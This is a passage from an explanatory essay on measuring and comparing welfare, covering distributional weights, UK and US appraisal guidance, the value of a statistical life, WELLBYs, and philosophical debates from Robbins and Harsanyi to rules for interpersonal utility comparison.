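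The philosopher Caspar Hare described a related puzzle about chance. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two job offers goes into the left envelope and which into the right, and someone then adds $1,000 to the salary in the left one. Every function in the set gives the left envelope a higher expected utility, because both envelopes have the same chance of containing each job. But the person knows that if they opened the envelopes, they would have no preference between the two offers, whichever way the coin had landed. Philosophers disagree about whether it is irrational to take the right envelope.

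Somebody also has to choose which utility functions to include in the set. The ends of a $100 to $300 range are no easier to justify than a single figure of $200. If we allow every possible exchange rate, the functions agree only when one option is at least as good as the others in every respect, which is rare in real choices. Averaging the functions, weighted by how plausible we judge each one to be, would give us a single utility function again, with one dollar value for a minute of commuting. When the functions disagree, a health service that has to spend its budget this year will need some other reason to choose one programme over another.

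## When can money stand in for welfare?

Someone who has never decided how much free time is worth as much as a year without back pain may still know what they would pay for each. Governments rely on this when they convert time, noise, injury and early death into pounds or dollars, add up the sums and compare the total with the cost of a policy. Money is a convenient common unit because costs are already measured in it and people are used to trading it for other things. The drawback is that some people have far more of it than others.

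### What willingness to pay measures

A person's willingness to pay for a benefit is the sum that would leave them exactly as well off, in their own view, as they were without the benefit. For someone with income y who wants a quieter street, it is the sum W for which

u(y − W, quiet) = u(y, noisy).

For a small benefit, W is roughly the utility of the quiet divided by the utility of one extra pound. An analyst who sees only W therefore can't tell whether it is large because the person cares a great deal about quiet or because they would hardly miss the money.

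Suppose two people would gain the same welfare from a quiet street, but an extra pound matters ten times as much to the poorer one. If the richer person would pay £300 for the quiet, the poorer one would pay only £30. Anyone who treats these sums as amounts of welfare will conclude that quiet does the richer person ten times as much good.

### Could the winners compensate the losers?

Almost every policy makes someone worse off. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test for such cases. A change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off, whether or not they actually do. In practice, an analyst adds up what the winners would pay for the change, subtracts what the losers would need as compensation, and approves the change if the result is positive.

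Suppose an airport could move a flight path away from 1,000 households with incomes of £100,000 and over 1,000 households with incomes of £10,000. Each richer household would pay up to £300 a year for the change, and each poorer one would want at least £50 a year to accept the noise. The gains total £300,000 a year and the losses £50,000, so the change easily passes a cost-benefit test. If each richer household paid £100 a year to a different poorer one, all 2,000 households would be better off.

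The test is attractive because it uses people's own valuations, and nobody has to judge whether one household's annoyance is worse than another's. If a government applies it to hundreds of decisions, most people may gain overall, even if they lose from some of them. Many economists add that if the overall result is too unequal, taxes and benefits are a better remedy than adjusting each decision about roads and airports.

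Amartya Sen made the best-known objection to the compensation test. If the winners do compensate the losers, everyone gains and we don't need the test to know that the change is good. If they don't, it is hard to see why the poorer households should be consoled that someone could have compensated them. The claim that gains and losses even out over time also fails if the noise, waste and traffic keep going to the same cheap neighbourhoods.

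The test can also give contradictory results. In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed that a change can pass the test and that, once it has been made, reversing it can pass too. This can happen because the change alters people's incomes and prices, and so what they would pay. The result may also depend on who has the quiet nights to begin with, because of the gap between buying and selling prices.

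### How much more is a pound worth to a poorer person?

The usual correction assumes that each extra pound or dollar adds less to welfare as a person gets richer, and then estimates how quickly its value falls. The simplest assumption is that utility is the natural logarithm of income. An extra $1,000 then adds

ln(11,000) − ln(10,000) = 0.095

for someone on $10,000, and

ln(101,000) − ln(100,000) = 0.010

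for someone on $100,000. The poorer person gains nearly ten times as much. The ratio would be exactly ten for a single dollar, but $1,000 is a large sum for someone on $10,000, and the last dollars of it add less than the first.

The new flight path looks much worse with logarithmic utility. Each richer household gains about 0.003 units of utility and each poorer one loses about 0.005, so the flight path reduces total welfare unless the richer households actually compensate the poorer ones.

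Utility might rise more or less steeply than a logarithm. Economists describe the steepness with the elasticity of marginal utility, η, which is the percentage by which the value of an extra pound falls when a person's income rises by 1%. Logarithmic utility has an elasticity of 1. For other values, the usual formula is

u(y) = y^(1−η) / (1 − η),

and the value of an extra pound is proportional to y^(−η). To turn sums of money into something closer to welfare, an analyst multiplies each person's gain or loss by a distributional weight,

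weight = (reference income / person's income)^η.

The choice of η matters a great deal, but changing the reference income only changes the unit, so it never affects which option ranks highest.

| Elasticity | Weight on £1 for someone with a tenth of the reference income | Weight on £1 for someone with twice the reference income |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weighting) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 1.25 | 18 | 0.42 |
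| 1.5 | 32 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.25 |

The flight path fails at any elasticity above about 0.78, because each pound lost by the poorer households then counts for more than six times as much as each pound gained. Two analysts who agree on every fact about the airport can therefore disagree about the decision if one uses an elasticity of 0.5 and the other 1.

### What elasticity does the British government use?

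The UK Treasury sets the rules for judging public spending in a manual called the Green Book. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), guidance that accompanied the February edition, adopts 1.0 for the elasticity, the value in the Treasury's 2003 manual. It also cites 1.3 from a 2008 study by Richard Layard and colleagues, and 1.5 from a 2018 study by Ben Groom and David Maddison.

That guidance concerns benefits at different dates. If people will be richer in thirty years, an extra pound will be worth less to them than it is to us, so the elasticity also helps determine how heavily a government discounts the future. For distributional weights between people alive today, the Treasury's 2022 manual used 1.3, so the same government had two different estimates of how fast the value of money falls as people get richer.

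*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review commissioned by the Treasury, recommended an elasticity of 1.25 for both the discount rate and the weights given to different income groups. Freeman and Groom accept that inequality between people differs from inequality between dates, but defend the single figure as a simplification. They base each group's weight on its median income relative to the national median. A pound for a group with half the national median income would count as £2.38, compared with £2 at an elasticity of 1 and £2.83 at 1.5.

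The British estimates come from very different kinds of evidence. One method assumes that Parliament designed income tax so that every taxpayer gives up the same amount of utility. The elasticity is then

η = ln(1 − marginal tax rate) / ln(1 − average tax rate).

For someone who pays 20% of their income in tax and 30% on the last pound, this method gives 1.6. Applied to the actual tax schedule, it gives about 1.5. A second method, based on how national consumption responds to interest rates, also gives about 1.6. A third, based on how much insurance people buy, gives 2.19. Layard and his colleagues used the relationship between income and life satisfaction and got 1.32, with 1 within the margin of error. Groom and Maddison pooled the evidence and got 1.53.

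These figures measure different things. A tax schedule reflects lobbying and the need for revenue as well as views about fair sacrifice, and someone may buy a lot of insurance out of anxiety. The life satisfaction estimate is the closest to what a welfare measure needs, but it depends on the spacing of the answers on the scale. Freeman and Groom give more weight to evidence from taxes, life satisfaction and expert opinion than to private saving and insurance. The median answer in their own survey was 1 among all respondents and 1.4 among experts. They call 1.25 a deliberate choice, and it is best understood as a compromise a government could reasonably adopt.

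The elasticity of marginal utility determines how much loss we should accept when moving money from one person to another who has half as much. At an elasticity of 1, the transfer increases welfare as long as less than 50% is lost on the way. At 1.25 the limit is 58%, and at 1.5 it is 65%. Someone who finds a 65% loss absurd has a reason to prefer a lower elasticity, whatever the insurance data show.

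According to the University of York (2026), ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and cut the main discount rate from 3.5% to 3%. We can't infer from the new rate alone which elasticity the government now accepts. The old 3.5% combined 0.5% for impatience, 1% for the risk of catastrophe and 2% for growth in consumption (an elasticity of 1 times growth of 2%). The review's calculation uses growth of 1.5%, so a higher elasticity goes with a lower rate. The review then checked the result against bond yields, surveys and foreign practice before settling on 2% plus 1% for risk.

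### Should analysts use the weights at all?

Even economists who accept that a pound matters more to the poor may object to weighting costs and benefits by income. At an elasticity of 1.5, an analyst using these weights would approve a project that costs a rich person £30 and brings £1 of benefit to someone with a tenth of the income. If the government instead taxed the rich person £30 and gave the money to the poorer person, the poorer person would get £15 even if half were lost along the way. These economists may therefore argue that nobody should accept a large weight when there is a cheaper way to help the same person.

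This argument is good where the cheaper way is available. But the official who appraises a road scheme usually can't change the tax system, and Parliament will not adjust benefits each time a flight path moves. One compromise is to cap the weights. If taxes and benefits can deliver 50p for each pound they take, a gain to a poor person should never count for more than twice its money value, because the government could provide it for that price. The cap only makes sense, though, if the government would otherwise make the transfer.

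To use weights, analysts must also work out who ultimately gains. A new park in a poor district may benefit tenants, or it may raise their rents and benefit their landlords. Giving the landlords' gains a weight of 10 meant for the tenants would distort the estimate more than using no weights.

The United States has changed its rules on weighting gains and losses by income twice in three years. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, the federal guidance on regulatory analysis, asks agencies to describe separately who gains and who loses, but recommends no weights. In November 2023 the Biden administration issued a new version that allowed weights and suggested an elasticity of 1.4, at which a dollar counts for 25 times as much to someone with a tenth of the income. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the White House budget office to revoke that version and restore the old one. *How the US Environmental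 Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (Hubbell and Krupnick 2026) treats the 2003 text as the guidance in force. Under that text, the standard US calculation gives a dollar the same value whoever receives it.

### The price of a small risk of death

The largest sums in many of these calculations come from the value of a statistical life. This is the amount people would pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death, divided by the size of the reduction. It isn't what anyone would pay to save a particular person. In Hubbell and Krupnick's example, people will pay an average of $10 each to cut their risk by 1 in 100,000. A hundred thousand such people would together pay $1 million and could expect one fewer death among them, so the value of a statistical life is $1 million.

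Economists estimate the figure from surveys and from real choices, such as taking a dangerous job for extra pay or paying more for a safer car. Actual American values are much higher than the one in the example. The US Department of Transportation used $13.7 million for 2024, which implies that the average person would pay $137 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. The figure applies only to small risks. Someone who would pay $137 to avoid that risk does not have $13.7 million to avoid certain death, and most people would not accept certain death for any sum.

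Richer people pay more for safety, so valuing lives strictly by willingness to pay would put a higher price on theirs. In 1995 a chapter for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change caused an outcry by drawing on estimates that valued a death in the richest countries at fifteen times a death in the poorest. American agencies avoid this problem at home by using one average value for everyone. This is effectively a distributional weight, because it values a poor person's safety at more than that person would pay for it.

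However, the agencies adjust only the benefit. Suppose a rule costs every household $100 and cuts the risk of death for one person in each household by 1 in 100,000. If that reduction is valued at $137, the rule passes. But a poor household that would pay only $40 for the reduction, and pays the full $100 through higher prices, is $60 worse off by its own valuation. If richer people paid for the rule, the poor household would gain. Whether a uniform value of life helps the poor therefore also depends on who pays.

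### What happens when an agency stops using prices?

In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published its analysis of new pollution limits for combustion turbines, which are mostly gas-burning machines that generate electricity. For decades the agency had put a dollar value on the health gains from reducing ozone and PM2.5 (particles fine enough to reach deep into the lungs), but it stopped doing so in this analysis. It still estimated how much pollution the limits would prevent and gave the costs to industry in dollars.

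The EPA argued that its earlier single figures had led the public to think it understood these health effects better than it did. It said it would not put a price on them until it was confident in the modelling. It particularly doubted the benefits of cleaning air that already meets the national standard. It also objected that most of the estimated benefits of many rules aimed at other pollutants had come from reductions in PM2.5 and ozone.

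Hubbell and Krupnick reply that the agency had published ranges and alternative estimates alongside its main figures for decades, and that outside scientific panels had repeatedly endorsed its methods. A national standard is a policy decision about an acceptable margin of safety, and studies have found that deaths keep falling as PM2.5 drops below it. An analyst should also count all the consequences of a rule, including its side effects. When the United States lowered its speed limit to 55 miles an hour in 1974 to save fuel, it also reduced road deaths, and it would be strange to leave out that benefit. Hubbell used to lead the EPA team that built its software for these estimates, so he is partly defending his own work.

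The EPA has a point that the relationship between PM2.5 and deaths is less certain at low concentrations, which it had acknowledged before. That justifies publishing a wider range, and perhaps a lower estimate, for those benefits, but it doesn't justify leaving out the rest of the benefits. The costs are uncertain too, because companies often find cheaper ways to comply than expected, yet the EPA still reported them in dollars, with only a few lines on the uncertainty.

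When officials subtract costs from benefits, a benefit without a price counts as zero. When the EPA tightened the PM2.5 standard in 2024, it estimated that the change would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032 and produce net health benefits of up to $46 billion. Without a dollar value for those deaths, the calculation would omit most of the case for the rule. The turbine analysis left out both the health effects and their dollar value. An agency that only distrusted the value of a statistical life could have published the number of deaths and let readers judge whether preventing them was worth the cost.

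### How much is a point of life satisfaction worth?

British officials can also start from welfare and convert it into money. They estimate how much a policy raises life satisfaction, express the result in WELLBYs (one point on a 0 to 10 life satisfaction scale for one person for one year) and multiply by a standard price per WELLBY. According to the OECD's *The WELLBY Well‑being Valuation Method in the United Kingdom*, that price is £13,000 in 2019 money, the midpoint between low and high estimates of £10,000 and £16,000.

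The Treasury's 2021 guidance on wellbeing derived the low estimate from the government's value for a QALY, about £70,000. The Treasury assumed that someone in full health would rate their life at 8, and that a life rated 1 would be no better than being dead. A year in full health is then worth seven points, and dividing £70,000 by 7 gives £10,000 per point.

The high estimate comes from the effect of income on life satisfaction. People with higher incomes differ from others in many ways, such as their health, so researchers used lottery wins, which are a matter of luck. Suppose satisfaction rises by 1.25 points whenever income is multiplied by about 2.7 (one unit on a logarithmic scale). Someone on £29,000 who gains a point for some other reason could then lose

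29,000 × (1 − e^(−1/1.25)) ≈ £16,000

and be as satisfied as before.

The two estimates are reassuringly close, but each could easily have been different. If a life rated 2 were as bad as being dead, the first would be about £11,700. If income had the smaller effect that many ordinary surveys find, say 0.5 points instead of 1.25, the second would be about £25,000. The estimates also measure different things. The price of a QALY is based on what people say they would pay for better health or lower risks, while the lottery figure is based on how satisfied people say they are after they get more money.

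The lottery formula would also put a different price on a point of satisfaction at each income. A point would be worth about £5,500 to someone on £10,000 and £55,000 to someone on £100,000. By using £13,000 for everyone, the Treasury counts a point equally whoever gains it, much as American agencies do with the risk of death. Analysts still count costs in plain pounds unless they choose to weight them.

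The range of prices put on a WELLBY can account for all the uncertainty in a published total. The OECD cites a 2022 strategy paper which estimated that raising life satisfaction in the worst-off quarter of places to the national average would be worth between £57 billion and £92 billion. Dividing the lower total by £10,000 per WELLBY and the higher by £16,000 gives about 5.7 million WELLBYs in both cases, so the £35 billion gap came entirely from the price.

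### Comparing income with deaths

Charities that work in very poor countries can't sensibly use unweighted dollars, since their donors may have a hundred times the income of the people they help. GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends global health charities, uses the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year as its unit. If utility is logarithmic, a doubling always adds ln(2), or about 0.69, whether it takes someone from $500 to $1,000 or from $50,000 to $100,000. The unit therefore includes a distributional weight with an elasticity of 1.

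In the values GiveWell adopted in 2020, preventing the death of a child under five from malaria counts for about 117 times as much as doubling one person's consumption for a year. Preventing a year of life with a fully disabling illness counts for 2.3 times as much. Doubling consumption for a year for 117 people who each live on $500 a year would take $58,500 in cash, so a programme that prevents a child's death for $5,000 looks far better than handing out the money.

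GiveWell based these exchange rates on surveys, giving 60% of the weight to its donors' answers, 10% to its staff's, and 30% to a 2019 survey by the research organisation IDinsight of poor households in Kenya and Ghana. IDinsight found that its respondents valued saving lives, relative to extra income, more highly than researchers had predicted from studies in rich countries. A large minority chose to save one life however many cash grants the interviewers offered instead. Those respondents have no finite exchange rate between income and deaths, so any average that includes them depends on how the analyst treats their answers.

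The Happier Lives Institute, another charity evaluator, uses WELLBYs. In a 2022 report it compared the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for insecticide-treated bednets, with StrongMinds, which provides group therapy for depression, mainly to women in Africa. Depending on the assumptions, the results ranged from the nets being 1.3 times as cost-effective as the therapy to the therapy being 12 times as cost-effective as the nets. The institute preferred the therapy on most assumptions. In 2023 GiveWell concluded that StrongMinds was about a quarter as cost-effective as the programmes GiveWell was then funding.

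Part of this disagreement was about facts. GiveWell expected the therapy to have smaller effects, especially on other members of the household, and the institute later lowered its estimates. But comparing the two in WELLBYs would have been difficult even if they had agreed on every effect, because counting a saved life in WELLBYs requires a neutral point, the score at which being alive is no better or worse for a person than being dead. We don't need a neutral point to value the therapy, because it doesn't change how long anyone lives.

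Some invented figures show how the ranking can change. Suppose $5,000 can either save one child, who would live another 60 years at a life satisfaction of 4.5, or treat 25 people for depression, each of whom would gain 2 WELLBYs. Suppose also that doubling someone's consumption for a year raises their life satisfaction by half a point. The therapy then produces 50 WELLBYs, which is worth 100 doublings. At GiveWell's rate, saving the child is worth 117 doublings, so it ranks slightly higher.

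In WELLBYs, the child's life is worth 60 × (4.5 − neutral point). If the neutral point is 1, as in the Treasury's conversion, that comes to 210 and the nets beat the therapy by more than four to one. If it is 4, the total is 30 and the therapy comes out ahead. The programmes' effects are the same in both cases, but the ranking changes at a neutral point of about 3.7.

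## Can one person's utility be added to another's?

Comparing bednets with therapy requires adding some people's gains to other people's, as do most public decisions. This is difficult because the unit of a VNM utility function is arbitrary. Suppose Ada and Ben are choosing a holiday to take together. Ada's VNM utility is 10 for the sea and 0 for the hills, and Ben's is 0 for the sea and 6 for the hills. The sea has the higher total, by 10 to 6. But if we double Ben's numbers, which doesn't change any of his preferences, the hills win by 12 to 10.

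Adding a constant to Ben's numbers would do no harm, because it would raise both totals equally. The problem is the choice of unit. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons thought this problem had no solution. *The Inscrutability of the Mind* (Levy and Peart, 2016) quotes at the start a passage in which he wrote that one mind might be a thousand times as sensitive as another, but that we could never discover the difference if it were the same for every feeling. Even Bentham had doubts about adding different people's utilities, and *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Binmore, 2009) quotes his remark that we might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears.

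### Robbins's objection

In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, the economist Lionel Robbins (1932) used this difficulty against the popular argument that moving money from rich to poor increases total utility, as long as it doesn't reduce production. He accepted that each person values an extra pound less as their own income rises, but denied that this shows a pound is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one.

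If we disagree about which of two goods A prefers at certain prices, we can ask A or watch A shop. It is harder to settle whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000. Asking them won't help, because each may claim to get more. A blood test wouldn't measure their satisfaction, and neither A nor B can look into the other's mind to compare.

Robbins imagined a visitor who insists that members of his own caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste. Robbins thought we could call this view hateful but could not prove it wrong or prove our own view right. He was willing to assume, for reasons of convenience or ethics, that people have equal capacities for satisfaction, and he believed that modern societies built on any other assumption are unstable. He objected only to presenting the assumption as a scientific finding.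 In his 1938 comment *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he called the practical implications of his disagreement with his critics very slender.

The book was nevertheless very influential. Scarantino, in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, ranks it as one of the twentieth century's two most important works on economic methodology. Its argument also applies to the distributional weights that governments use today, which assume that the same curve relates income to welfare for everyone.

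Robbins seems to have asked for too much proof. We believe that someone with a crushed hand is in more pain than someone with a paper cut because human bodies are similar and react in similar ways. If two castes have the same nerves and behave alike, the claim that one feels ten times as much is a poor explanation of what we observe. Such evidence supports rough comparisons, but it rarely gives us the ratio we need to decide whether Ada's 10 outweighs Ben's 6.

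### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 Harsanyi showed that three assumptions commit us to adding utilities, even if we have no idea how to compare them:

- what is better or worse for each person, including among gambles, satisfies the VNM axioms;
- what is better or worse overall satisfies them too;
- if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

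Philosophers call the last assumption Ex-Ante Pareto. If all three assumptions hold, one gamble is better overall than another exactly when it has a higher weighted sum of people's VNM utilities, with a positive weight for each person.

In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) give a proof that uses little more than coin tosses. To adapt it to Ada and Ben, we assume they can travel separately, and we score each person's favourite holiday 1 and least favourite 0. A weekend in the city scores 0.4 for Ada and 0.7 for Ben. The overall score is 1 when both get their favourite holiday and 0 when both get their least favourite. We want to find x, the overall score when both go to the city.

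In one coin toss, heads sends both Ada and Ben to the city, and tails gives both their least favourite holiday. In a second toss, heads sends only Ada to the city and tails sends only Ben, and the other person gets their least favourite holiday. Each person has an even chance of the city in either toss, so the tosses are equally good for each of them and, by Ex-Ante Pareto, equally good overall. The first toss is worth half of x, the overall score when both go to the city. The second is worth half the sum of the overall score when only Ada goes and the overall score when only Ben does. So x must equal that sum.

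For Ada, the city is exactly as good as a 40% chance of her favourite holiday and a 60% chance of her least favourite. If Ben gets his least favourite either way, the city for Ada and this gamble for Ada are also equally good overall. Let w be the overall score when Ada gets her favourite and Ben his least favourite. Then sending only Ada to the city is worth 0.4w. If v is the corresponding score for Ben, sending only him is worth 0.7v, so

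x = 0.4w + 0.7v.

The same reasoning works for other holidays and for larger groups.

The theorem does not fix Ada's weight w or Ben's weight v, so if they have to travel together, any of the three destinations could be the best choice. The sea is worth w, the hills are worth v and the city is worth 0.4w + 0.7v. The city beats the sea if Ben's weight is more than six sevenths of Ada's, and beats the hills if his weight is less than four thirds of hers.

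Harsanyi compared this with decisions under uncertainty, where a rational person has to act as if they assigned probabilities to events, even with little evidence. Similarly, anyone who accepts his assumptions has to act as if they could compare Ada's gains with Ben's.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that the weights are equal if we add the principle that two outcomes are equally good when they differ only in who has which level of welfare. Everyone then gets the same function from welfare to utility. But we can apply this principle only if we already know when Ada and Ben are equally well off. Harsanyi's other well-known argument has a similar requirement. In that argument, the morally better option is the one a rational observer would prefer given an equal chance of being anyone affected, so the observer has to compare being Ada by the sea with being Ben in the hills.

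People who care about equality may reject the step with the two coin tosses. In the first toss, either Ada and Ben both go to the city or neither does. In the second, one of them always does worse. An egalitarian could prefer the first toss, but that preference violates Ex-Ante Pareto because each person's own prospects are the same in both.

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond raised a different problem. Suppose only one person can have a treat, and giving it to Ada would be just as good as giving it to Ben. The independence axiom then implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than giving it to Ada, although the toss seems fairer. One reply is that being denied a fair chance is bad for Ben, so the description of the outcome should include it.

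### Is a sum of VNM utilities a sum of welfare?

Utilitarians want to maximise total welfare, and Harsanyi believed his theorem supported this aim. Sen replied that the theorem establishes only a sum of VNM utilities, with "no independent concept of individual utilities" to connect that sum to welfare.

Suppose each person's VNM utility is the square root of their welfare. If two people have 5 units of welfare each, their utilities add up to about 4.47. If one has 10 units and the other has 0, their utilities add up to about 3.16. Total welfare is the same in both cases, but the sum of utilities is higher when welfare is distributed equally. The theorem would then support prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off.

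The economist John Weymark developed the objection further. The VNM axioms concern only how a person ranks gambles. We usually represent that ranking by expected utility, but the cube of expected utility would represent it too, and the formula for the overall ranking would then no longer be a simple sum. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark later accepted that John Broome and Mathias Risse had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he still thought their reply gave no compelling moral reason to use the VNM scale.

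Even if Sen is right, the theorem implies that our attitude to inequality between people has to match our attitude to risk within a life. With square roots, a certain 5 units is better for Ada than an even chance of 10 or 0, and it is also better for two people to have 5 each than for one to have 10 and the other nothing. A utilitarian who relies on Harsanyi's theorem has to hold that the two options are equally good in each case. Risking all her welfare on an even chance of doubling it must then be no worse for Ada than keeping it.

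Most of the British adults who gambled over imaginary lives valued a point near the bottom of the life satisfaction scale more than one near the top. They may have been averse to risks to welfare. Or a point near the bottom may be a larger amount of welfare, in which case they could be neutral about such risks. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know what makes two amounts of welfare equal.

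Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, argues that "well-being" had no precise quantitative meaning before decision theory. She compares it to the size of boxes. A box with sides twice as long as another's has four times the surface area and eight times the volume. Workers who care only about which boxes fit through a door can rank them by size without having settled what "twice as big" means. Similarly, people could say which lives were better without having settled what makes one difference in welfare twice another. Harsanyi used gambles to settle this. On this view, he did not confuse VNM utility with a separate quantity called welfare, because nobody had yet specified one.

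Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list several ways to settle this without gambles, such as comparing years of life or counting the smallest noticeable differences in pleasure. The most general method is to compare changes directly. Suppose Ada judges, without considering risk, that going from no friends to two is a bigger gain than going from two to ten. If such judgements are meaningful, they define amounts of welfare that VNM utility might not match.

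Greaves's reply is most convincing when we compare whole lives, because few people have a clear idea what would make one life exactly twice as good as another. It is less convincing for pain, which seems to have an intensity that doesn't depend on which gambles anyone would accept. Her reply also covers only the scale for a single person, and she treats the comparison between Ada's unit and Ben's as a separate issue.

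Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, instead start from an independent concept of welfare, as Sen had asked. They imagine a utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare. They assume that each person's welfare and VNM utility rank these outcomes in the same order, but not that the two measure the differences between outcomes in the same way. Crucially, they also assume that the utilitarian can extend this ranking to gambles in a way that satisfies the VNM axioms and Ex-Ante Pareto. They prove that each person's welfare must then be a positive affine transformation of their VNM utility.

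A utilitarian regards giving two people 5 units of welfare each, 10 and 0, or 0 and 10 as equally good, because each totals 10. By Harsanyi's theorem, the same ranking must also come from a weighted sum of their VNM utilities. The weights must be equal for 10 and 0 to tie with 0 and 10. But if each person's VNM utility is the square root of their welfare, equal weights make 5 each score higher than the other two, so the three cannot tie. Fleurbaey and Mongin show that any other curved relationship leads to the same kind of conflict.

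A supporter of Sen can reject the assumption about gambles. Suppose everyone prefers a certain 4 units of welfare to an even chance of 10 or 0. A utilitarian might still favour the gamble, because its expected welfare is 5. This position is consistent, though it violates Ex-Ante Pareto if we go by people's own preferences. Fleurbaey and Mongin doubt that any utilitarian theorist would defend it. They also acknowledge that their argument supports only weighted sums of welfare, so someone who counts Ada's welfare twice as much as Ben's could satisfy all of Harsanyi's conditions.

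### What would adding welfare mean?

When we add the lengths of two rods, the total is the length we would get by laying them end to end. In *The Sum of Well-Being*, Nebel asks what the corresponding operation is for welfare.

His question is about levels of welfare, which are harder to add than gains and losses because adding levels requires a real zero as well as a common unit. If two rooms are both at 2 degrees Celsius, it makes no sense to add their temperatures and get 4 degrees, though we can add the rises in temperature when we heat them. If the same people will exist whatever we choose, we can compare options by adding gains and losses, so a common unit is enough. If our choice affects how many people exist, we also need a real zero for welfare.

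One way to add different people's welfare is to imagine a single person living through periods of all their lives, one after another, and take that person's welfare as the total. But this assumes that a good year is worth the same whatever comes before or after it. Many people think a life that gets steadily better is preferable to one that gets steadily worse, even if the individual years are equally good. The method also implies that enough barely worthwhile hours would be better for a person than any wonderful life, however long.

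We could instead combine whole lives into a population, but we would have to say what increases when we add another life. If it is the population's goodness, we must accept that a population is better whenever its total welfare is higher, which an egalitarian who wants to balance total welfare against equality can't do. If we say that the population simply contains more welfare, we have assumed what we wanted to explain. Some quantities don't add up when things are combined, and Nebel points out that a pile of feathers, however large, does not contain as much density as an anvil.

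Nebel also considers living whole lives one after another, such as Britney Spears's life followed by Napoleon's. Whether this is possible depends on what makes someone the same person over time. The proposal also implies that anyone with a good life would be better off living it again and again. His last proposal combines the basic facts that are good or bad for people, such as someone being happy now. This works only if we can always find equally good facts about a single person that do not interact with one another, which is a very demanding requirement.

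Nebel concludes only that we can't assume total welfare is meaningful, not that it is meaningless. When the population is fixed, we can avoid the question by adding gains and losses, but we still need a unit that Ada and Ben share.

### Three rules for a common unit

Suppose Ada and Ben are again travelling together and have four options, including staying at home. Ben's utilities now run from 0 to 100, a scale that represents his preferences as well as any other. Suppose also that Ada notices a difference between two options only if her utilities for them differ by at least 1, and Ben only if his differ by at least 5. The last three columns of the table give each option's total under three rules for choosing the unit.

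| Option | Ada | Ben | Equal ranges | Equal variance | Noticeable steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | **2.81** | 10 |
| City | 4 | 70 | **1.1** | 2.72 | 18 |
| Hills | 0 | 100 | 1.0 | 2.28 | **20** |
| Home | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.40 | 5 |

Each rule selects a different holiday, although Ada's and Ben's preferences are the same throughout.

The first rule divides each person's scores by the difference between their best and worst options, so that everyone's scores have a range of 1. Its supporters call it relative utilitarianism, and the economists Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens gave axioms for it in 1999. The main problem is that an option nobody wants can affect the result. Suppose a travel agent also offers a cruise, which Ada likes no better than the hills and which would make Ben so seasick that he scores it −100. Ben's range doubles, so the differences between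 his other options count for half as much, and the sea now has a higher total than the city. Using the best and worst lives imaginable instead of the options on offer would avoid this, but it would give someone with a vivid fear of torture less influence over where to go on holiday.

The second rule gives everyone's scores the same variance, a measure of how far they are spread around their average. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord argue in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that this is the most plausible way to give everyone an equal say. We divide each person's scores by their standard deviation, which is 3.56 for Ada and 43.8 for Ben. The rule uses the scores of every option, so one extreme score has less influence than it does with equal ranges. But the result depends on how the agent lists the options. If the agent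 lists two identical beaches instead of one, Ada's standard deviation rises to 3.82 and Ben's falls to 42.7. The city then beats the sea by 2.69 to 2.62, only because the sea was listed twice.

*Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, a LessWrong post, describes another rule of this kind, which sets each person's best option to 1 and the average of their options to 0. This rule would select the city here. In an earlier post, *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a collaborator of Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord writes that their joint search for a principled rule had, in a sense, failed. The post adds that any rule that respects Pareto is vulnerable to both irrelevant options and lying, unless one person decides everything.

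Equal ranges and equal variance also ignore how much is at stake for each person. If Ada needs sea air for her asthma and Ben mildly likes hills, both rules still give Ben's preferences the same range or variance as Ada's. This is fair in the way that one vote per person is fair, but it is harder to defend if the purpose is to measure who gains more.

The third rule counts the smallest differences each person can detect, an idea the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed in 1881. Someone may not taste the difference between one grain of sugar in a cup of coffee and two, or between two and three, but can easily tell no sugar from a spoonful. Psychologists usually define a just noticeable difference as the smallest change a person detects 75% of the time. Counting these differences solves the problem we started with, because if we double Ben's numbers, the smallest difference he can notice also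 doubles, and there are still 20 noticeable steps between the sea and the hills.

Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, derive this rule from one axiom. When a choice affects only one person, society prefers an option if and only if that person does, and is indifferent if that person can't tell the difference. The smallest step Ada can notice is therefore the smallest step in her position that matters to society, and the same holds for Ben. When options are a whole number of these steps apart, society must rank them by the total number of steps.

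The rule gives sensible results in many everyday cases. A disabled driver may notice every extra hundred metres between the car park and the shop, while other drivers hardly notice them. A starving person notices the bread that ten cents will buy, but someone who spends $500 a day would barely notice an extra dollar. Argenziano and Gilboa can therefore defend progressive taxes with a testable claim about perception, which partly answers Robbins. They recognise, however, that counting one person's step the same as another's is still a moral judgement.

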